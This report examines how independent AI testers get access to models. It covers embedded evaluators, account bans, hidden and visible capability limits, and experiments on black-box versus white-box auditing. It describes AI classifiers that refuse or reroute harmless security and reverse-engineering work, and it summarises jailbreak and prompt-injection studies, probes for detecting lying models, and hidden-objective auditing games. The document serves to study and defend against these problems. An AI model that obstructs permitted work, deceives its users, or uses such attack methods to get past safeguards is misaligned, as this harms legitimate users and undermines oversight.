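| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards desired results | Copies of the model from that run, its outputs and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring | A few models, their written reasoning, selected tests and records of earlier runs |

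The projects are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

The assessors can publish, but with restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can see the report before release and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model deceived testers far more often than a released model did, the public report could include only the released model's results.

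Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also tell the public if restrictions affected its conclusions, and it plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers would know that something was missing even if they couldn't find out what.

Apollo works under different restrictions. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

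Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI but uses computing, equipment and office space that OpenAI provides. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest, and must approve them before they start. Its general protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, though Transluce describes it as independent. Transluce's announcement mentions no appeal to an outside body.

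Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings, so its role is less like an independent audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Anthropic's first arrangement was with Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty's staff will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

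Anthropic's agreement with Accenture promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but leaves many details unsettled. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but says pooled or government funding would be better.

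In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that METR, a nonprofit, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that standard because it has many other clients, but a large contract could still make its staff reluctant to upset Anthropic.

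### Deep access on the company's terms

The argument for giving a few experts deep access is strong. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive and some could be used by criminals. A trusted evaluator can examine the evidence privately and publish its conclusions. Evaluators inside a company can also watch decisions being made while there is still time to change a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to invite outside testers.

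Apollo and Transluce may describe the limits of their work, which is an improvement on undisclosed private testing. OpenAI can block some of their evidence, but the two assessors can tell the public that it did so. Mowshowitz notes that no law required OpenAI to start the pilots, and he considers the assessors credible.

Critics object that OpenAI has delivered much less than Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees can help assessors notice what they have missed.

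Under Apollo's rules, its assessors have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly might therefore keep silent. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

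By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was also complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. OpenAI could still widen access in later phases, but Apollo can't count on that when planning its work.

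Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. They warn that evaluators could come to serve the industry's interests, and that regular work inside AI companies reinforces a narrow view of what evaluation is for. They want evaluators to examine everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks. For example, the same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

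OpenAI's first assessments fit that criticism. All four concern alignment, safeguards or training, and none focuses on bias or false advice to users. These may be sensible priorities after the Hugging Face attack. But if other evaluators build their skills around what OpenAI and Anthropic request, they could neglect flaws that matter to the public but that neither company asks about.

The small number of evaluators adds to this risk. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a weakness in its methods could leave the same problem undetected at both. But its experience at one company could also help it spot problems at the other, and a newcomer would lack that experience.

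### What teachers and beginners get

A university lecturer is most likely to get access through programs that offer credits or seats. Under the Claude Team Plan for Scientists, a laboratory head can add researchers once Anthropic has verified the group, and Lavinda hoped to include students this way. But because the plan is meant for scientific research, it may not cover an ordinary class or a project on jailbreaks. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is a closer match because it supports safety research, although the lecturer would need to present the work as a project.

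Lavinda looked only for research programs, so her list doesn't measure how many offers exist for teaching. Planning a course around these research programs could be hard. A lecturer applying in spring for an autumn course needs to know when access ends and whether students can join, and most of the ten programs leave at least one of these unclear. Even a full year of credits may not cover a second run of the course.

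People who teach themselves have fewer options because they often have no university or nonprofit to apply through, and may have no finished work to support an application. OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits would mainly save them money, since they could buy API access anyway. Deeper access is for people who already have a track record.

Beginners may still benefit indirectly from the work inside companies. If METR or Apollo publishes its methods in enough detail, a teacher could have a class repeat part of the work on an open-weight model. But redactions could remove the most instructive examples. Students might, for instance, learn how experts search for deception without seeing the conversation in which the experts found it.

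Public computing time may be more useful for teaching white-box methods. With an allocation from a program such as the NAIRR pilot, a research group could run an open-weight model too large for its own machines and let students examine the model's activations. The students wouldn't need a provider's permission, but they would still depend on the public program for computing time.

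## Reports of avoided topics, suspended accounts and withdrawn models

Testers without special access use ordinary accounts, so what they test may depend on what they think a provider will tolerate. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues described how this affected their field. Most of the group worked at American universities, and their experience covered AI testing, privacy, security and law.

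They observed that most independent red teaming used Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's ChatGPT, for different reasons. Testers could attack Llama on their own computers, without an account that could be suspended. OpenAI's models were powerful, easy to reach through an API and popular with the public. Fear of suspension could explain the work on Llama, but the work on ChatGPT looks more like a preference for testing widely used models.

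Longpre and colleagues described researchers being cautious, for example by testing text instead of tool use. This caution would do more harm now than in 2024, because models now often work as agents. Some researchers were also unsure whether they could publish a working attack and shared it only with close contacts, so other testers couldn't repeat the work or learn from it.

Researchers also complained of favoritism. They had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programs, while applicants without contacts might never hear back. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a backlog of applications could partly explain this. OpenAI could clarify the matter by publishing acceptance rates for applicants with and without contacts at the company.

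Longpre and colleagues note that their informal discussions left out people who had decided against safety research, lacked access to the models or feared legal trouble. The discussions could therefore understate how many people the rules deter. But the group was also trying to persuade companies to protect researchers, which gave it a reason to emphasise the problems.

Fear didn't stop all serious work. Longpre and colleagues list many attacks that outsiders had published, including ways to remove a model's safety training through the provider's own fine-tuning service.

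The 2026 interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues are more recent, but they recruited people who had published collections of attack prompts, so they were unlikely to reach anyone who had abandoned a project out of fear. A better survey would look for those people, perhaps among applicants rejected by access programs or students who changed thesis topics.

### Midjourney's bans

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, did this most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but the case of one tester, Reid Southen, is public. Southen also co-wrote the paper, so his case and the paper aren't independent evidence.

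In late 2023, Southen, an artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*, found that short prompts made Midjourney's newest model produce images nearly identical to shots from well-known films. He then began working with Gary Marcus, a writer and AI researcher. They describe in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* how they got recognisable characters without naming the characters or their films. The single word "screencap" produced images that closely resembled film frames.

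Marcus wrote at the time that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history on the day he found the problem. Southen opened more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscriptions. Midjourney gave no warning or justification, according to Longpre and colleagues. Just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause to its terms threatening legal action or a permanent ban for users who try to violate intellectual property rights.

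The timing suggests Midjourney was reacting to the criticism. But Southen's prompts did produce images of copyrighted characters, so the company may have thought it was enforcing an ordinary rule. Without an explanation from Midjourney, outsiders can't tell which it was.

The bans made the research more expensive but didn't prevent it. Longpre and colleagues write that repeated suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars, and that new accounts are hard to open because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses. A professional artist may get around this more easily than a student with one bank card. Marcus and Southen also got similar images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, which showed that the flaw wasn't limited to Midjourney.

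A second Midjourney user, Boucher, told the Daily Dot that the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article appeared about an exploit he had found. He had come across it by accident while asking for images of a "dystopian resort". As in Southen's case, this version of events comes from the banned user. Boucher said that Midjourney hadn't answered the publication's questions.

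### A hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

A provider can also weaken the answers a user gets without suspending the account. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers for several sensitive subjects. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently, including requests for help with the systems that train such models or with the design of AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording of the system card, in which Anthropic described the model and its safety tests. Under that wording, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user, by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or using a small amount of extra training.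 Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), a developer who trains small models for a travel app wrote that if Fable 5 gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, his problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

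Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 11 June, describes a visible limit instead. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers flagged requests and the user sees which model replied. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and gives the refusal category, unless the developer has chosen to switch models automatically.

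A hidden limit undermines a test because the tester doesn't know which answers the provider has weakened. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 engineering tasks to see how much it could speed up AI research. The model would solve 60% of them without a limit, but a hidden limit on half the tasks cuts its success rate on those to 30%.

| | Hidden limit | Visible block |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at full strength | 100, of which the model solves 60 | 100, of which the model solves 60 |
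| Limited tasks | 100, of which the model solves 30 | 100, with no answer |
| What the evaluator reports | The model solves 45% of the tasks | The model solves 60% of the tasks it could attempt, and the other 100 are untested |

Repeating the test would only make the evaluator more confident in the 45% figure. That figure is accurate for a user sending the same requests, but it understates what the model can do. Someone who found a way around the limit, or who worked at Anthropic, would have a more capable model than the report described.

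The low share of affected traffic gives a tester little reassurance. The limit was aimed at one subject, so it could have affected most of the requests in a test of whether a model can help build other frontier models. If it had instead applied at random to 0.03% of requests, a test of 1,000 requests would have had about a 74% chance of avoiding it entirely (0.9997^1000 ≈ 0.74).

A provider that weakens a model could also confuse researchers who look for models that deliberately perform worse than they can. The two cases may look the same from the outside, so a tester might report that a model was deceptive when its provider had weakened it.

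Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), explains why the limit was hidden. A visible block shows people which requests get through, so they can keep rewording a forbidden request until it works. The provider then needs a broader filter, which blocks more harmless requests. Mowshowitz still prefers a visible limit, even if it affects ten times as many requests, because a hidden one makes everyone suspicious of every odd answer.

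He adds that every AI company already suppresses some answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training. Testers have always had to work with that. The June limit was harder to account for because Anthropic applied it only to certain requests, so two testers who asked about the same subject in different words might have reached models of different strength.

The hidden limit lasted a few days at most, so it probably distorted few tests. Critics learned of it from Anthropic's own system card. Without that disclosure, a tester would have had to infer the limit from weak answers.

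### The suspension of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

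The order followed the Amazon researchers' report that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *The Wall Street Journal* found that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of its concern, Anthropic complained that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

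Two days later, 54 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly in future (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could find the same kinds of flaws, and that the order took a good tool away from defenders.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

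This suspension differs from Midjourney's bans because the provider didn't choose it and the people who lost access hadn't broken any rules. A tester halfway through a study of Fable 5 had to stop for almost three weeks. A downloaded model would have kept running, although governments can also restrict the release of open weights.

Testers who resumed work in July also had to deal with changed safeguards. Some users thought the model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that an outside benchmarking company found that the model's weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that worked on 11 June but failed on 2 July would therefore be evidence about the new classifier, and possibly not about the model.

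### The cost of a wide safety margin

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, on top of those already caught by Fable 5's wide safety margin. To see how these false alarms can add up, suppose a model handles 100,000 sessions, 100 of them started by attackers.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' sessions blocked | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Share of harmless sessions blocked | 1% | 5% |
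| Harmless sessions blocked | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The wide margin stops nine more attackers and interrupts about 4,000 more harmless sessions. That may be worthwhile if one attacker could disable a hospital, but much less so if the attacker could get the same help from another model.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The rate is probably much higher for people who work in security, because their ordinary requests resemble an attacker's. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers repeatedly routed requests to that model. A student who chose Fable 5 to learn about software security would therefore have done much of the practice with Opus 4.8.

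Attacks on Fable itself can have the same problem. Anthropic tested attacks on Fable's successor, Fable 5.1, and every successful attack worked on the fallback model, according to paddo. A tester therefore needs to check which model answered before claiming to have broken Fable 5.1. The blog post also cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1. The two models have the same weights, and Fable 5.1 scored lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

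Anthropic has since relaxed some of the restrictions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. The Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do something similar in June, so by autumn students could practise a skill that they couldn't practise on Anthropic's best public model that summer.

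### Whether testers will still report what they find

The suspension could make testers less willing to report a bypass. Since June, they have had to consider that a report could lead the government to withdraw the model from everyone, including the testers themselves and others who use it to defend their systems. Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor, so testers can't assume that only a serious flaw would have this effect.

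Reporting privately to Anthropic may not remove the risk. When the company announced Fable 5's return, it promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. That is reasonable for a flaw that could help someone attack a power grid, but a tester may not know in advance how Anthropic or the government will judge a less serious one. Some testers may wait, tell only friends or study less sensitive flaws, as Longpre and colleagues had observed two years earlier.

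Others may have a stronger reason to report a jailbreak. A company could do so to get a competitor's model restricted, or a researcher might want the attention. Amazon's motives are harder to guess because it is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it also stood to lose from the suspension.

The episode also showed testers that a report can lead to action. Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks, opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor important reports around the clock. If the government accepted Anthropic's proposed severity scale, a minor finding would be less likely to cause another shutdown, and testers would have less to fear from reporting it.

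Anthropic and HackerOne could test these predictions about how people will behave by publishing how many jailbreak reports they receive each month and how serious they are. A fall in reports alone wouldn't prove that testers were afraid, since stronger safeguards would also mean fewer jailbreaks to report.

### Blocks and bans over reverse engineering

In autumn 2026, people began using a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) to reverse-engineer software on devices they owned. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program works, often from its compiled code because the source code isn't available. REA lets coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do much of this work. People used it to replace the software on smart TVs, remove advertising and revive gadgets that their makers had abandoned.

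Some of them soon ran into the providers' safeguards. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, collected reports from users of both companies' agents. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) adds dates for several of them:

- **12 October:** A user reported that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried REA with Codex.
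- **23 October:** Another user, log4j, who had worked on Samsung TVs, reported a ban that cost them about $500. They said they had never used the account to find or exploit vulnerabilities.
- **26 October:** OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was on the way.
- **2 November:** A developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after Codex had carried out a security review of the developer's own code.

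Gogineni's post is one engineer's explanation, not a formal promise from OpenAI. By 10 November, the company hadn't said how many accounts it had restricted or whether it would restore them. The warning on 2 November suggests that the fix had not yet solved the problem. An accidental ban can do as much damage as a deliberate one, since the user loses the account in both cases.

The reports about Anthropic concern refusals, not bans. In *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026), the German site KIberblick found no formal ban on reverse engineering at either company. It explains that when a classifier in Claude Code flags a cybersecurity request to Fable or Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 answers it and handles the rest of the session until the user switches back.

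That rule can spoil a long test. Suppose a student gives Fable 40 tasks in one session, and each has a 5% chance of triggering the classifier. If the student never switches back, Fable will answer only about 17 of them on average, and the older Opus 4.8 will answer the rest. A student who attributed all 40 answers to Fable would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

Koebler thinks the restrictions show large AI companies protecting other large companies from their customers. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to examine devices, thinks instead that AI companies set strict filters because they are under pressure not to help criminals. He says every block he has seen fell into the "cyber" category.

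Brown's explanation fits Gogineni's post and the safety margins better, but Koebler may be right about some restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, Anthropic has confirmed one set of limits that appears to protect game makers. Koebler also mentions the shutdown of Decomp.wtf, a project for reverse engineering games. VPNLab.io found that the project's author closed it because other people who decompile games objected, not because of pressure from an AI company.

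Nobody outside the companies knows how common these blocks are. The reports come from people who chose to post about them, and a user OpenAI banned for good reason might also claim to be innocent. The reports still show that people can lose access while doing work that an OpenAI engineer says is allowed.

Reverse engineering a television differs from red teaming a model because the AI is the tool rather than the target. But a red teamer who uses a coding agent to inspect an AI application could trigger the same classifiers, and might then avoid security tasks on an account they also need for their job or studies.

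Some users are moving to models they can run themselves. Brown told Koebler he was buying the hardware to do this because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He recently used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank.

If someone like Brown moves to a local model, no provider can interrupt his work, and he gains access to the model's weights. Beginners will find the move harder because it takes a powerful computer and some skill. Those who can't afford it may keep using a commercial agent and skip the tasks that could make them lose their accounts.

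## Experiments comparing what testers can find with different models and access

A tester who moves from a commercial model to a downloaded one gains access to the model's internals but stops practising on the models most customers use. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much more a tester can find with the internals than through an API, and on how well practice on one model carries over to another. Researchers have run experiments on both points, though usually with AI models in place of human testers.

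### What prompts alone can miss

Stephen Casper and colleagues give the main argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so black-box tests can show that a flaw exists but can't rule one out.

With white-box access, testers can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail. These inputs often look like nonsense, so a person writing prompts would be very unlikely to try them. Testers can also fine-tune the model to see whether it still has dangerous knowledge, or alter its activations, which exposes some failures that are hard to trigger with text.

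Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by matching their politics. Through an API, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If a classifier can't use the activations to distinguish the groups, that is stronger evidence than similar answers alone that the model treats them alike.

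Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients work less well on text than on images, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. Their case for deeper access is therefore strongest for flaws that prompts rarely expose. Their paper reviews techniques, so it doesn't measure how many more flaws a tester would find with that access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, while an inspection of the weights may not. Evaluators don't always have even that access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the three METR researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face couldn't query the main model involved.

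Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to help companies and evaluators describe such arrangements more clearly. The levels are meant to fit the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
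| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, which can include word probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on the tester's data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests and how well its filters perform | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3 | White-box, which adds gradients, all activations and direct tests of the safeguard classifiers | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

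Professional evaluators with black-box access may still get more than an ordinary customer. Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access versions of a model without safety training and a switch that turns off its classifiers, neither of which a student with an ordinary account usually has. The time allowed for testing also matters. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

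### A refusal with no visible cause

The switch for classifiers is useful because, as Longpre and colleagues noted, testers often can't tell whether a filter, the model or the interface caused a refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that replace a flagged answer with a standard refusal, so testers may not be able to identify the cause from the wording. If a student sends 100 attack messages to a commercial assistant and gets 10 harmful answers and 90 copies of the same short refusal, the student may not know how many of the 90 came from a filter.

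Two very different systems could produce the student's results:

| | Weak model behind a filter | Stronger model with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the filter stops | 80 | 0 |
| Messages that reach the model | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate once a message reaches the model | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful answers if all 100 messages get past the filter | about 50 | 10 |

The last row assumes that the messages the filter blocked would have worked as often as those it let through. The student would report a 10% success rate for both systems, but an attacker who learned to evade the filter would do five times as much damage to the first system as to the second. An evaluator who could turn off the filter and resend the messages would see the difference. A provider could also help ordinary users by labelling the source of each refusal, as Anthropic does for some blocked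 API requests to Claude Fable 5.

Blank replies can be even more confusing. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tried 94 prompt injections on each of ten small open-weight models. Six never failed, but two of those six, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often returned nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues counted the blanks as safe and attributed them to a safety mechanism.

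In the jailbreak tests, the researchers dropped several models because of timeouts and missing replies, which this time they blamed on unstable software. Phi-3 and Mistral were among the dropped models, so some of the earlier blanks may also have been crashes. Because these models have open weights, anyone can download them and more easily find the cause by checking whether they started to write an answer.

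### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps compared with more data or computing power. They didn't expect the trade-off to follow a neat formula, so they ran experiments instead of trying to prove a general result. The auditor in these experiments was a "probe", a small neural network trained to detect a problem in another model. The method had five steps:

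1. Choose a problem and gather examples for which the right answer is known.
2. Train a probe with a set amount of each resource: how far into the model it can see, how many queries it gets, and how many parameters it has.
3. Score the probe on new examples.
4. Repeat this for every combination of resources, with 64 runs of each.
5. Connect the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line joins "little access, many queries" to "deep access, few queries", an auditor can replace one resource with the other.

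They applied this to bias, dishonest developers and lying models. For bias, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average outputs for two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs, which any API user can see.

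Access mattered much more when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's output for a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe with access to only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was given the number behind the prediction, and by about another 0.11 when it was given access to the model's hidden layers.

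The experiments on lies used recorded conversations with four open-weight language models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true.

| What the probe could see | Average score with 100 conversations | Average score with 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
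| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many conversations didn't make up for the missing layer, although they could for one of the four models, Mistral. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor negotiating with a company could therefore ask for only one layer near the output and lose little, at least for this kind of lie.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as a model pretending not to know an answer. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data or deeper access sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

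These results may not apply to human testers, who can form a theory and try something new, while a probe learns only from the examples it gets. The bias and dishonesty tests also used tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than a chatbot.

Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which human teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only API access did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. With so few teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

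### Do attacks carry over between models?

Attackers have often used open-weight models to prepare attacks on commercial ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed using white-box access to an open model. If attacks developed this way still transfer, a student can learn on a laptop and apply the results to a commercial product.

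More recent competitions suggest that whether an attack on one model also works on another depends on the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and that models from the same company had similar weaknesses. Students who have only attacked weak models may therefore have few attacks that work on strong ones, and those who have only attacked one company's models may be less prepared for another's.

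*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later prompt injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

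Some attack strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so attacks may carry over less than they seem to. Adapting attacks is still a useful skill for a red teamer.

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen, an open-weight model, but failed on every closed model they tried. Because they selected these attacks for publication, the set doesn't show how often attacks on Qwen also work on other models. Companies receive the attacks on their own models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States receive the full data. A student who studies the public set sees only attacks that failed on commercial models, so the set is a poor guide to the products the student may later test.

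### The same attacks on open-weight and commercial agents

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to find attacks that worked on an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.1, then compared eight other agent set-ups by replaying the same attacks unchanged. In 1,998 tasks a third party had hidden instructions where the agent would read them, and in 1,878 the user was the attacker. The agents worked in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal, and software checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether money had moved.

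| Model and agent software | Hidden-instruction attacks that worked | User attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight), OpenAI Agents SDK | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight), OpenClaw | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
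| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, looks safer than the two commercial models in the same software. But it completed only about a third of the ordinary tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it couldn't carry out the harmful steps. On customer-records software, for example, it completed 4.2% of ordinary tasks, and 9.3% of hidden-instruction attacks against it worked.

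Lack of ability doesn't explain all the results. On medical tasks, GPT-OSS-120B completed only 35.8% of the ordinary work, yet hidden-instruction attacks succeeded 62.1% of the time against it, compared with 37.5% against GPT-5.4. A student who practises on this model could therefore underestimate an attack in one setting and overestimate it in another. Testers can check whether an agent is able to carry out an attack by openly asking it to perform the same steps for a harmless purpose. If it can't, the failed attack isn't evidence that the agent resisted.

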